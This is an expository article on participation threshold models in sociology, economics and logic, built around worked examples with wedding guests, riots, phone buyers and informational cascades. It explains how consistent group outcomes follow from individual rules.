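# "I go if at least k others go": participation thresholds as a model of social influence in group decisions

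## What does the rule "go if at least n/2 minus one others go" say?

A participation threshold is the smallest number of other people who must take part in something before a given person takes part too. A worker may join a strike once thirty colleagues have joined, and a guest may go to a party if about half the people on the list are going. Sociologists, economists, game theorists and logicians use such rules as a simple model of social influence. They can work out what a group may end up doing from the rules its members follow.

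In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave the standard definition of a threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a decision before a given person does. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, voting, the adoption of birth control in Korean villages, and leaving a boring lecture. The n/2 minus one rule comes from later work in logic that represents each person as a small computer program.

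### Four wedding guests

*Logic Programming with Social Features* (Buccafurri and Caminiti, 2008) opens with four people invited to the same wedding party. Guest 1 will go only if enough of the others go. Guest 2 may or may not go, and if he goes, he may or may not drive. Guest 3 would like to go with guest 2 but does not trust his driving, so he goes only if guest 2 goes and does not drive. Guest 4 stays home.

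Going and driving are tolerated actions for guest 2, meaning he accepts them but does not require them, so they may or may not occur. Guest 1 goes when at least n/2 − 1 others go, where n is the number of people on the guest list. With four guests, that means at least one other person. Only guest 2 has a real choice, so we can find every possible outcome by considering each of his options.

If guest 2 stays home, so does guest 3, who goes only if guest 2 goes. Guest 4 stays home in any case. Guest 1 goes only if at least one other guest does, so he stays home too, and nobody goes to the party.

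If guest 2 goes and drives, guest 3 stays home because of the driving. One other person is enough for guest 1, so guest 1 goes too.

If guest 2 goes and leaves the car behind, guest 3 has what he wanted and goes too. That makes two others, one more than guest 1 needs, so he also goes, and only guest 4 stays away.

Buccafurri and Caminiti list exactly these three outcomes. There is no fourth, because guest 2 tolerates driving only if he goes, and once he has chosen, the rest follows. Guest 3's decision depends only on guest 2's, and guest 1's depends on those of three people whose decisions don't depend on his. The same four rules allow both an empty party and a party of three, because each of the three outcomes is a consistent outcome, that is, a set of participants in which everyone, inside and outside it, follows his own rule.

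### Why "minus one"

Guest 1 wants the people at the party to make up at least half of the guest list, and if he goes he will be one of them. Let m be the number of others who go. With guest 1 added, the party has m + 1 people, so his condition is

m + 1 ≥ n/2, or, taking one from each side, m ≥ n/2 − 1.

With four guests, he needs one other, and the two of them are half the group. With ten guests, he needs four others, and the five of them are again half. With eleven guests, n/2 − 1 is 4.5, so he needs five others. That makes six of the eleven, a strict majority (more than half), because an odd number of people cannot split into equal halves. Buccafurri and Caminiti allow only whole numbers as bounds in their formal definition, so anyone writing the rule for eleven guests would have to enter 5 instead of 4.5. In general, the threshold is n/2 rounded up to a whole number, minus one.

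| Guests on the list (n) | n/2 − 1 | Others needed | At the party, oneself included | Others needed, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 of 10 | 40% |
| 11 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 of 11 | 45% |
| 100 | 49 | 49 | 50 of 100 | 49% |

Subtracting one matters most in small groups. At a wedding with a hundred guests, it lowers the requirement from 50 others to 49, which hardly anyone would notice. With four guests, it halves the requirement, from two others to one. With two, it removes the requirement, because one person is already half the group and can go whatever the other does.

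In the wedding story, guest 1 needs only one other guest to go. Buccafurri and Caminiti write his rule with n/2 − 1, and a footnote works this out as one for four guests. Their prose could be read as requiring two, because it says that guest 1 waits for "at least the half" of all the guests and adds in a parenthesis that he himself does not count. Half of all four guests is two, and half of the three others is one and a half, which also means at least two people. Their list of outcomes confirms that one is enough, since guests 1 and 2 go together when guest 2 drives. If guest 1 needed two others, he would stay home and guest 2 would arrive alone.

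Both versions use "half" correctly. A guest who waits for half of the *others*, rounded up, is always in a strict majority once he joins, for example three of four, six of ten, or six of eleven. A guest who waits for at least n/2 − 1 others accepts an exact half when n is even, so he needs one person fewer. When n is odd, the two rules agree.

The rule subtracts one because guest 1 counts only the others, as he has not yet decided whether to go himself. Suppose his rule were instead "go if at least two of the four go, me included", and only guest 2 is going. Guest 1 would then keep to his rule whether he went, making two, or stayed home, leaving one, so the rule does not determine his choice. When he counts only the others, he finds one person going, which meets the threshold of 4/2 − 1 = 1, and he goes.

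Counting oneself makes sense when people choose repeatedly, because everyone looks at the previous round and the rule is therefore not circular. *Majority dynamics with one nonconformist* (2016), a mathematical paper about networks whose members repeatedly revise an opinion, allows both conventions, since a person counts himself if the network includes a link from him to himself. Someone who counts himself and has a threshold of five needs only four others to continue if he took part last time, but five others to start if he stayed out.

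Authors also differ in what n stands for. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, switches partway through to a population of n + 1, so that n is the number of others each person faces. In his notation the wedding has n = 3, and guest 1's threshold would be written (n − 1)/2, which is still one person.

### At least and at most

Guest 1 follows an at-least rule, under which he acts when k or more others act. His threshold, k, does not include himself. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) likewise defines a threshold as the minimum number of other active members a person needs before joining.

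A person with k = 0 goes no matter what the others do. Granovetter calls such people "instigators", because someone has to break the first window in a riot. A person with k = n − 1 goes only if everyone else does. A person with k = n never goes, because there are only n − 1 others to count, so guest 4 can have a threshold of four. Granovetter assigns a threshold of 100 percent to people who would never join. Granovetter and Soong (1986) explain in a footnote to *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand* that such people would buy only when everyone, themselves included, had already bought.

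Granovetter lets thresholds be numbers or proportions, whichever suits the case, and remarks that the mathematics is the same. This is true for a group of fixed size, but when the size changes, the two kinds of threshold can lead to different decisions. Suppose ten people are invited to a party. A guest who wants at least four others to go behaves the same as a guest who wants at least half the list to go, himself included. If the hosts invite ten more people, the first guest still needs four others, but the second needs nine.

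Under an at-most rule, by contrast, a person acts only while no more than h others act. In Buccafurri and Caminiti's example of a seating plan for the same wedding, one guest will sit at a table only if at most two others sit there, so h = 2. Mathematicians often write such a rule as "fewer than t", which is equivalent when h = t − 1. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) gives "anti-threshold" as the usual name for models with at-most rules in the current literature, with "anti-coordination" and "nonconformist" as alternatives. The best-known network model with at-least rules is called "linear threshold".

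Both kinds of rule are special cases of a cardinality condition, a condition on how many members of a group have some property. The notation [l, h] means "at least l and at most h". Buccafurri and Caminiti again don't count the person whose rule it is, and if a bound is omitted, they set l to 0 or h to n − 1. Guest 1's condition is therefore [1, 3], and the condition of the guest who dislikes crowded tables is [0, 2].

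Some people have both a lower threshold, at which they join in, and an upper one, at which they stop. Granovetter and Soong imagine a consumer who gives in and buys a push-button telephone when 20 percent of his friends have one, but comes to prefer the old rotary dial again when 90 percent do.

### How many, or who?

Buccafurri and Caminiti use two everyday cases to show that only some social rules are about numbers. In the first, a person who needs a new mobile phone collects opinions on a particular model, from colleagues or the Internet, before deciding whether to buy it. In the second, two people shopping together do not want to be dressed alike, so one of them leaves an item on the rack if the other has chosen it.

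The phone buyer has a cardinality condition. If she wants five good opinions, any five will do, and her threshold is five. She is counting opinions rather than purchases, but a cardinality condition can count either. The shopper has an identity condition, which depends on what one named person does. Guest 3 at the wedding has one too. He cares only whether guest 2 comes without the car, regardless of how many other people go or drive.

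A rule about numbers discards a lot of information, and Schelling's paper gives a way to measure how much. If each person's choice matters separately, n others can present someone with 2ⁿ different situations, one for every combination of their choices. If only the number going matters, there are n + 1 situations, from nobody to everybody. Guest 1, facing three others, would have eight combinations or four counts to consider, and each guest at a party for ten would have 512 combinations or ten counts. An at-least rule is simpler still, because it needs only the number at which "stay" changes to "go". Schelling confined his analysis to situations in which only numbers matter. Such rules treat guest 2 and guest 3 as interchangeable, so if guest 1 would rather spend the evening with one of them, his threshold does not show it.

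Some cases fall in between. Granovetter considers a man with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd of a hundred, of whom 48 have joined a riot. If he counted everyone equally, he would stay out. But he has twenty friends in the crowd, fifteen of whom have joined, and a friend influences him twice as much as a stranger. Counting each friend double, he perceives 63 rioters in a crowd of 120, or 52.5 percent, so he joins. His rule still has a threshold, but whether it is met now depends on who has joined as well as how many.

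The shoppers' rule becomes a rule about numbers when the group grows. With only two shoppers, "not if my companion has it" and "only if nobody else has it" always give the same answer, because the companion is everybody else. Schelling observes, when he extends a two-person game to many players, that "the other" and "all others" are the same only when there are two people. If a third friend joins the trip, the two rules can give different answers, because a shopper who still watches only her first companion may buy the same coat as the third friend.

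If she minds matching anybody at all, she needs a condition for each of her friends: not if the first has it, not if the second has it, and so on. These conditions treat all her friends alike, so she doesn't need to name them and can use an at-most rule with h = 0 instead. Granovetter and Soong include this rule in their model of consumer demand, which gives each buyer a band of acceptable levels of buying. The person they call a "contrarian" has the band [0, 0], so he buys if and only if no one else did. Clothing is among their examples of goods that lose their appeal when too many people have them.

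Once the rule is about a number, that number can vary. Among two hundred wedding guests, a woman may tolerate one or two dresses like her own, so h is one or two instead of zero. The identity condition remains right only when the reason concerns a particular person, as with two sisters who will stand next to each other in all the photographs.

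## Why would a sensible person follow such a rule?

A sensible person might go to a party only if at least four others go because he enjoys a full party more, because he takes their going as a sign that the party will be good, or because he worries about what they will think if he stays home. But what he counts depends on his reason, and a change that moves the threshold for one reason may not move it for another.

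### Wanting company

Suppose each other guest adds 5 to the value of a party for someone, and going costs him 20 in travel, a present and a babysitter. If m others go, going is worth 5m − 20 to him and staying home is worth 0. He would lose 5 with three others there and break even with four, so his threshold is 4. (It would be 5 if he went only when he gained by it.) In general, if each other person adds b and going costs c, the threshold is c/b, rounded up to a whole number.

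An externality occurs when one person's choice affects what another person gets. Schelling analysed either-or choices with externalities by drawing two curves, one for what a person gets from going and one for what he gets from staying, each plotted against the number of others who go. The threshold is the number at which the curve for going rises above the curve for staying.

The curves need not cross at all. A whaler may catch more by ignoring a voluntary limit, however many others observe it. He will then ignore it, even if all the whalers would do better with the limit than without it. The curves can also cross twice, as in Schelling's example of a committee meeting. Members have no reason to give up an afternoon for a meeting that will lack a quorum or one that is already well attended. A member therefore goes only when the number of others going lies between two bounds, which is a cardinality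 condition [l, h].

The number of people taking part often matters because of something else that depends on it. Schelling's double-parked driver wants safety in numbers, and Granovetter's rioter is less likely to be arrested in a larger crowd. These benefits need not grow by the same amount with each additional person. Granovetter's model requires only that the net benefit of joining cross zero at most once as the crowd grows.

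A threshold shows where the two curves cross, but not how far apart they are elsewhere. If each other person adds 5 for one guest and going costs 20, that guest has a threshold of 4. A second guest, for whom each other person adds 50 and going costs 200, has the same threshold. If both now have to pay 10 for a taxi, the first needs six others (30/5) and the second only five (210/50, rounded up). Schelling makes the same point about whole groups. People who join early may be those who gain most from others' joining or those who mind the cost least, and a list of thresholds doesn't show which.

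### Wanting to be on the bigger side

Some guests care more about avoiding the minority than about having company. Suppose a guest wants his side, going or staying home, to include at least half of the n people on the list. If he goes, he needs at least n/2 − 1 others to go too, the same threshold as guest 1 has at the wedding.

Staying home can also satisfy him. If m others go, staying home puts him on a side of n − m, which is big enough when m ≤ n/2. This range overlaps with the range in which going satisfies him. With four guests and one other going, he would be on a side of two if he went and a side of three if he stayed, and both are big enough. His wish therefore gives a threshold of n/2 − 1 only if he prefers the party when both choices satisfy him. If he wanted to be on the *larger* side, he would stay home in this example and, in any group of even size, wait for n/2 others.

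Irfan and Ortiz (2018), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, give a general form of such rules. Each person adds up the influence of everyone who has chosen an action, subtracts the influence of everyone who has chosen the opposite, and acts if the balance exceeds a personal cut-off. Influences may differ in strength, and a negative influence means that one person's decision to go makes another less willing to go. If all influences equal one, a person who wants to match the majority of the others has a cut-off of zero. Guest 1's cut-off is lower. He goes even when one other guest is going and two are staying home, a balance of −1, because his own arrival makes the sides even.

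### Treating opinions as evidence

The phone buyer who collects opinions uses them as evidence of whether the phone is good. She gains nothing from other people's owning it. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the phone is good, and she asks nine people. Each judges independently and is right 70 percent of the time, whether the phone is good or bad.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. Her starting odds are 30 to 70, or 3/7. A favourable opinion is 7/3 times as likely if the phone is good as if it is bad (0.7 divided by 0.3), so each one multiplies her odds by 7/3. Each unfavourable opinion multiplies them by 3/7. With f favourable opinions out of nine, her odds become

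3/7 × (7/3)ᶠ × (3/7)⁹⁻ᶠ = (7/3)²ᶠ⁻¹⁰.

| Favourable opinions out of nine | Odds that the phone is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 49 to 9 | 84% |
| 7 | about 30 to 1 | 97% |

If a good phone would please her as much as a bad one would annoy her, she buys when the probability that the phone is good is above 50 percent. She is still undecided after five favourable opinions but convinced after six, so her threshold is 6.

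The exponent, 2f − 10, is the number of favourable opinions minus the number of unfavourable ones, minus one more for her initial doubt. Six favourable opinions against three make her 84 percent confident, and so would 51 against 48, because the lead is three in both cases. Five favourable opinions with none against would make her 97 percent confident, but five out of nine leave her at 50 percent. Counting favourable opinions alone therefore works as a rule only if she decides beforehand how many people to ask. The guest who wants company only has to count the people at the party, but the buyer also has to subtract the people who disliked the phone.

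### Why copied choices carry little evidence

The calculation above assumes that the nine people formed their opinions independently. If they are all repeating what one reviewer wrote, their nine favourable opinions count as one, and the buyer should be 50 percent sure instead of 99.9 percent.

People can copy one another in this way even when each of them reasons well. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes a hundred diners who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Diners can see where earlier diners went but not what tips they had. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A chooses first.

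The first diner goes to A. The second can work out that her tip favoured A. His own tip for B cancels it, so he falls back on the 51 percent chance that A is better and goes there too. He would have gone to A whatever his tip was, so the third diner learns nothing from his choice and faces the same problem he did. She also goes to A, and so do the other ninety-seven, although the hundred tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed his own tip, the third would have known of one tip for each restaurant, added her own, and chosen B. The rest would have followed her there. Banerjee calls the harm the second diner does to everyone behind him the "herd externality".

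Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow those ahead of him whatever his own information suggests. This differs from an ordinary cascade of participation, in which people join because the count has reached their thresholds. During an informational cascade, the count keeps growing but nobody learns anything more from it.

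In their simplest model, people in a queue decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of the same size. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p. The first person follows his signal. Suppose he adopts. If the second person's signal is good, she adopts too, and if it is bad, the two signals cancel and she tosses a coin. After two adoptions, the third person adopts even if his own signal is bad, and so does everyone after him. After two rejections, everyone else rejects. If the first two people make different choices, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process begins again.

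The people in this queue have a threshold for how far adoptions lead rejections, not for the total number of adoptions. Once the lead reaches two, everyone after that adopts. A newcomer who knows only the size of the lead can decide as well as one who knows the whole history.

For p = 0.7, the accuracy of the phone buyer's advisers, their formulas give a 79 percent chance that a cascade begins with the first two people and about a 0.04 percent chance that none has begun after ten. One cascade in four leads people to the wrong choice. Someone who ignored the queue and trusted his own signal would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so watching the others hardly helps. Nine people who compared their signals and went with the majority would be wrong only about 10 percent of the time.

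A buyer who is 50 percent sure that a phone is good sees nine people in a row buy it, each after watching the ones before. Only the first two purchases are evidence, and the second is weaker because it may have been decided by a coin toss. Together they raise her confidence to 75 percent, and a thousand more purchases would not change it. Nine independent favourable opinions would have raised it above 99.9 percent.

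A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. Bikhchandani and his co-authors prove that one piece of public news, slightly less reliable than a single person's private signal, can do this even after millions have adopted. The next person whose own signal is bad can add it to the bad news, and the two together outweigh what the first two adopters knew. By contrast, they argue, conformity that rests on penalties, shared benefits or a taste for conforming grows firmer as more people join. In one of their cases, the share of growers in a New Mexico village who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The case matches the model only loosely, because the growers probably learned this by eating the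 corn, but they stopped planting it even though most of their neighbours had planted it too.

Informational cascades arise when people see what others do but not what those others know. If everyone in the queue could see the earlier signals as well as the earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary signals would lead later people to choose differently. The phone buyer should therefore ask owners what they have found out for themselves, instead of counting phones. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) say that watching others can lead to efficient pooling of information, as well as to mistakes or a complete halt to learning.

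### Wanting approval

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained that researchers used "group influence" for several different things. They defined informational influence as influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". They called expectations positive if meeting them leads to good feelings between people and disappointing them leads to estrangement.

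The two kinds of influence usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person may voice an opinion he does not hold in order to agree with his friends, or accept an opponent's view as evidence without any wish to agree with him. Deutsch and Gerard also compare other people with a measuring instrument. Someone who misjudges the length of a line may change his mind when a trusted instrument gives a different answer, and a wish to please plays no part in that change.

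A wish for approval can also produce a threshold. Suppose a guest expects to dislike a party, which would make him 12 points less happy, while staying home would make him 3 points less happy for each person there who notices his absence and thinks less of him. If everyone there would notice, staying home is as bad as going when four others attend, so his threshold is 4, the same as that of the guest who wants company. If only half would notice, his threshold is 8, and if nobody would, he stays home however many others go.

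Granovetter takes an example from the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them didn't think it right to break the law, or even particularly want to, but none could admit this without losing status. Once others had joined in stealing a car, a boy who hung back risked being called a sissy, so the boys had low thresholds even though most disapproved of what they were doing.

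One threshold can also rest on several motives. Schelling quotes a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so anyway "because the other guys don't". Some players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. A player worried about disadvantage cares only how many opponents wear helmets, while one worried about looking timid also cares why they wear them. Schelling observes that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A rule requiring helmets can therefore change what people think of wearing one, as well as how many players do.

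### Does a threshold only redescribe what people do?

In his 1978 book *Micromotives and macrobehavior*, Schelling returned to hockey helmets and other binary choices. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he suggested applying the same kind of model to attendance at faculty seminars, pick-up volleyball, jaywalking and applause. The motives in these cases surely differ. A volleyball player needs other players to have a game, while someone who claps at the end of a dull concert may only want to avoid being the only person not clapping.

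Granovetter accepts this and calls the threshold "purely behavioral". He also says that it is specific to a situation, so a person's threshold can differ from one riot to the next. One objection is that the threshold then seems to describe what a person did without explaining it. If a guest joins when four others have, his threshold was four, and if he waits for seven the next time, it was seven that time.

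Even on a single occasion, though, an at-least rule excludes some behaviour. Someone who joins when four others have joined but leaves when the number reaches six, with nothing else changed, is not following such a rule. Granovetter adds that his model would in effect fail if nearly everyone's threshold were 0 or 100 percent, because people would not be responding to one another. His example, borrowed from Max Weber, is people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. These tests show whether people have thresholds, but they give no reason to expect any particular number. To predict the number, we need to know the motive, because each motive ties the threshold to something that can change independently of the count.

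Three people might each buy a certain phone once six of their nine colleagues own and praise it, but for different reasons. The first wants a spare charger to always be available at the office. The second wants a good phone and reasons like the buyer in the Bayesian example. The third doesn't want to be the odd one out.

| What changes | Wants a spare charger | Wants a good phone | Wants to fit in |
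|---|---|---|---|
| The six who praise it all relied on one review; the three critics tested it themselves | No change | Probability falls from 84% to 7%; does not buy | No change |
| Each opinion is right 55% of the time instead of 70% | No change | Threshold rises to 7 | No change |
| Each opinion is right 90% of the time | No change | Threshold falls to 5 | No change |
| A plain case hides which model it is | No change | No change | No number is enough |
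| The colleagues become close friends | No change | No change | Threshold falls |

The quality of the opinions matters only to the second buyer. Deutsch and Gerard similarly predicted that people take less information from others whose judgement they doubt, though they had no data to test this. They meant it to correct the common idea that people follow a group more when a question is hard. If a question is hard for everyone, the others' answers are as doubtful as one's own.

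Deutsch and Gerard tested whether being visible to the group affected people's answers. Students matched the lengths of lines after learning the answers of three other people, who were unanimously wrong in 24 of 36 rounds. The students averaged 7.08 errors in the group's direction when they sat face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. The drop is consistent with a wish for approval. Deutsch and Gerard attribute at least part of the remaining errors to students using the others' answers as evidence about the lines, although many students did not realise that their own answers were anonymous.

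Deutsch and Gerard also ran a condition in which they kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. The average rose to 12.47. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, and none did in the anonymous condition without a prize. So hiding a person's choice does not always remove the normative motive, because he may still conform out of loyalty. The prize could also have made the others seem more careful, which would be informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard thought this unlikely, because the others had reason to answer correctly with or without a prize.

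The motives also differ in whether their effects last after a person leaves the group. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally changes people's private beliefs, and the change lasts. The second buyer should therefore go on recommending the phone after she changes jobs, whereas the third has no reason to keep his if his new colleagues all use something else.

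Higher stakes are a poorer test, because the result depends on which stakes rise. Doubling every gain and loss leaves all three thresholds unchanged. A higher price alone can raise all three, but not always enough to require another person. If the second buyer would lose three times as much from a bad phone as she would gain from a good one, she has to be 75 percent sure, and six favourable opinions are still enough. She needs a seventh only when the loss is more than about five times the gain.

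## Given everyone's rule, who ends up going?

Once we know everyone's threshold, we can work out which outcomes are consistent with those thresholds without considering the reasons for them. There are often several. The one the group reaches depends on who is taking part at the start, and sometimes on the order in which people decide.

### A test for consistent outcomes

Suppose everyone follows an at-least rule. A consistent outcome with m participants exists if and only if exactly m people have thresholds of m − 1 or less and nobody has a threshold of m.

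If m people go, each participant sees m − 1 others going, so every participant must have a threshold of m − 1 or less. Each person at home sees m people going, so everyone at home must have a threshold of m + 1 or more. Therefore, nobody can have a threshold of exactly m.

In any consistent outcome where m people go, they are the m people with the lowest thresholds. A group therefore cannot have two different consistent outcomes of the same size, and everyone who goes in a smaller outcome also goes in a larger one.

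Take six friends invited to a picnic, with thresholds 0, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5.

| Friends going (m) | Thresholds of m − 1 or less | Thresholds of exactly m | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | No |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Either three friends go or all six do. Five friends would be willing to go together, since each needs at most four others, but the sixth would see five people going and join them.

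Now suppose everyone has the rule of guest 1 at the wedding, with a threshold of n/2 − 1, and the list has at least four people. Because everyone has the same threshold, the number of people with thresholds of m − 1 or less is 0 when m is small and n when m is large. It can equal m only if m is 0 or n. Both outcomes are consistent because nobody has a threshold of 0 or n, so either nobody goes or everyone does.

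For example, if ten guests each want at least half the list to go, including themselves, everyone has a threshold of 4. If five go, each of them sees four others going and is satisfied, but the five at home see five people going and join them. If four go, each sees only three others and drops out. So either all ten guests go or none do, even though each would be satisfied with five.

### The smallest and largest outcomes

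We can find the smallest consistent outcome by starting with nobody going and repeatedly adding everyone whose threshold the current count meets, until nobody new joins. At the picnic, the friend with threshold 0 joins first, then the two with threshold 1. The others have thresholds of at least 4, so the process stops with three people going.

To find the largest group, we start with everybody and keep removing anyone whose threshold is higher than the number of others left, until nobody else leaves. At the picnic nobody leaves, because even the friend with threshold 5 has five others.

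Adding people gives the smallest consistent outcome because it never adds anyone who is missing from any other consistent outcome, S. The first people to join would go even if nobody else did, so they belong to S. Each later person joins because enough others have already joined. Those others all belong to S, so he must belong to S too. Removing people gives the largest consistent outcome by the same argument in reverse, since nobody in S ever has a reason to leave.

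This argument requires only that more participants never make anyone less willing to go. Whenever the rules have this property, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest consistent outcome, whose participants go in every consistent outcome, and a largest one, which includes everyone who goes in any consistent outcome. The theorem also covers rules such as "I go if my sister goes" and "I go if at least k of my friends go". It does not cover rules such as "I go if at most k others go", because an extra participant can then make someone else stay home.

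The smallest outcome is grounded, because it builds up from people who would go even if nobody else did. Any larger outcome is self-supporting. If all six friends go to the picnic, for example, the last three go only because of one another. Logicians disagree about whether to accept self-supporting outcomes.

### Granovetter's two crowds

According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding about such models was that they can have several equilibria, his term for consistent outcomes. Granovetter asked which equilibrium a crowd would reach if it started with nobody taking part.

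Granovetter imagined a crowd of a hundred people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all hundred are rioting. No other outcome is consistent, because at every smaller size somebody's threshold equals the number already rioting.

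If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins him because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting first. The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, but Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first as radicals running riot and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

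In the changed crowd, all hundred people rioting is still a consistent outcome, because even the person with threshold 99 would see enough others rioting to carry on. The riot stops at one person because it starts from nobody and no one has a threshold of 1. If an outsider broke a second window, both people with threshold 2 would join, and the rest would follow.

Other gaps are wider. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) compares two groups of ten people, both with an average threshold of 4.5. In the first group, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and all ten people join. In the second, five people have threshold 0 and five have threshold 9, and only the five with threshold 0 join. All ten joining is again a consistent outcome for the second group, but four outsiders would have to join to bring it about.

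### When the order of moves matters

If nobody is going at first and everyone whose threshold is met eventually joins, the group reaches the smallest consistent outcome. The result is the same whether people join one at a time or all at once, and even if some delay, because the argument for the smallest outcome does not depend on the order in which they join.

The order does matter if each person gets only one chance to decide. Suppose someone asks each person in Granovetter's original crowd once whether he will join the riot. If the questioner starts with threshold 0 and works up, all hundred say yes. If he starts with threshold 99 and works down, the first 99 people refuse because nobody is rioting, and only the instigator, who is asked last, says yes. The person with threshold 1 would also have joined if he had been asked after the instigator.

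The timing of decisions can also affect who ends up going if people can leave as well as join. Suppose two friends each go to the gym only if the other does, and at the moment only Anna is going. If Ben decides next, he joins her, and they both keep going. If Anna decides next, she stops, and neither goes. If they always decide at the same moment, each copies what the other was doing, so they keep alternating, with only one going at a time. Models of riots usually assume that nobody leaves, because a person who has broken a window cannot undo it. This assumption rules out the last two outcomes.

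### The curve and the diagonal

For a large crowd it is easier to work with shares than with individual people. Let r(t) be the share taking part at step t, and let F(r) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below r. Everyone whose threshold has been met takes part at the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

We can follow this on a graph by plotting F alongside the diagonal, where the two axes are equal. From the current share on the horizontal axis, we move vertically to the curve to find the next share, then horizontally to the diagonal, then vertically to the curve again. The steps end where the curve meets the diagonal, because the next share then equals the current one. In Granovetter's original crowd, the curve runs one person above the diagonal until everyone has joined. Changing one threshold from 1 to 2 lowers the curve to the diagonal at one point, and the steps end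 there.

The recurrence compares each person's threshold with the total number of people taking part, which includes that person once they have joined. This makes no difference when a crowd grows from zero, because people decide to join before they are counted. When a crowd shrinks, the result can be off by about one person.

A meeting point is stable if attendance returns to it after a small disturbance. This happens when the slope of F there is less than 1. The slope is how many more people each extra person brings in. If the slope is one half, ten extra people bring five more, who bring two or three more, and the effect dies out. If the slope is 2, ten extra people bring twenty more, and attendance moves further from the meeting point. On the graph, the curve crosses the diagonal from above at a stable point and from below at an unstable one.

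Suppose thresholds are spread symmetrically around 50 percent, with most people near the middle, as in F(r) = 3r² − 2r³. The curve meets the diagonal at 0, 50 and 100 percent, where its slopes are 0, 1.5 and 0. Participation is therefore stable at 0 and 100 percent but unstable at 50 percent. If 60 percent take part at first, participation rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 percent over the next five rounds, while a start of 40 percent leads to a fall to 35, 28, 20, 10 and 3 percent.

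A small change in the spread of thresholds can also determine whether a whole crowd joins in. Granovetter considered a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* that the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, has to reach 12.2 before a lone instigator can bring in the rest. Under the recurrence, the riot stops at about four people when the standard deviation is 12 and takes in everyone when it is 12.5. A wider spread puts more people at low thresholds, which lifts the curve above the diagonal.

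### Drawing thresholds at random

The recurrence assumes that the thresholds in a crowd follow F exactly, but a real crowd is a sample, and one missing threshold can end a cascade. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, by the physicist José Fontanari, gives the exact probability of each possible final size. One instigator starts, and each of the other n − 1 people independently draws a threshold, where F(m) is now the probability that a person's threshold is m or less.

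For a cascade to stop at m people, three things have to come together. Some set of m − 1 people must join the instigator, they must be able to join without the process stalling on the way, and the remaining n − m must all have thresholds above m. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a, the probability is

P(m) = C(n − 1, m − 1) × Q(m) × (1 − F(m))ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Q(m) is the chance that a particular set of m − 1 people all join. To find it, imagine that the instigator and these people are alone. Their cascade must stop somewhere between 1 and m, so Q(m) is whatever remains after we subtract the chances of stopping earlier:

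Q(m) = 1 − the sum, for j from 1 to m − 1, of C(m − 1, j − 1) × Q(j) × (1 − F(j))ᵐ⁻ʲ.

Since Q(1) = 1, we can work out Q(2), then Q(3), and so on.

Suppose a group has one instigator and two other people, who each draw a threshold of 1, 2 or 3 with equal chances. Someone with a threshold of 3 never goes, because there are only two others to follow. Then F(1) = 1/3 and F(2) = 2/3. The chance that only the instigator goes is (2/3)² = 4/9. Q(2) is 1/3, so the chance that exactly two people go is 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The chance that all three go is Q(3) = 1 − 4/9 − 2/9 = 1/3. We can check these results by listing the nine possible draws.

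| Thresholds of the other two | Final size | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, 3 and 3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 1 and 3, 3 and 1 | 2 | 2/9 |
| 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 1 | 3 | 3/9 |

When both draw a 2, all three taking part would be consistent, but neither will be the second to join.

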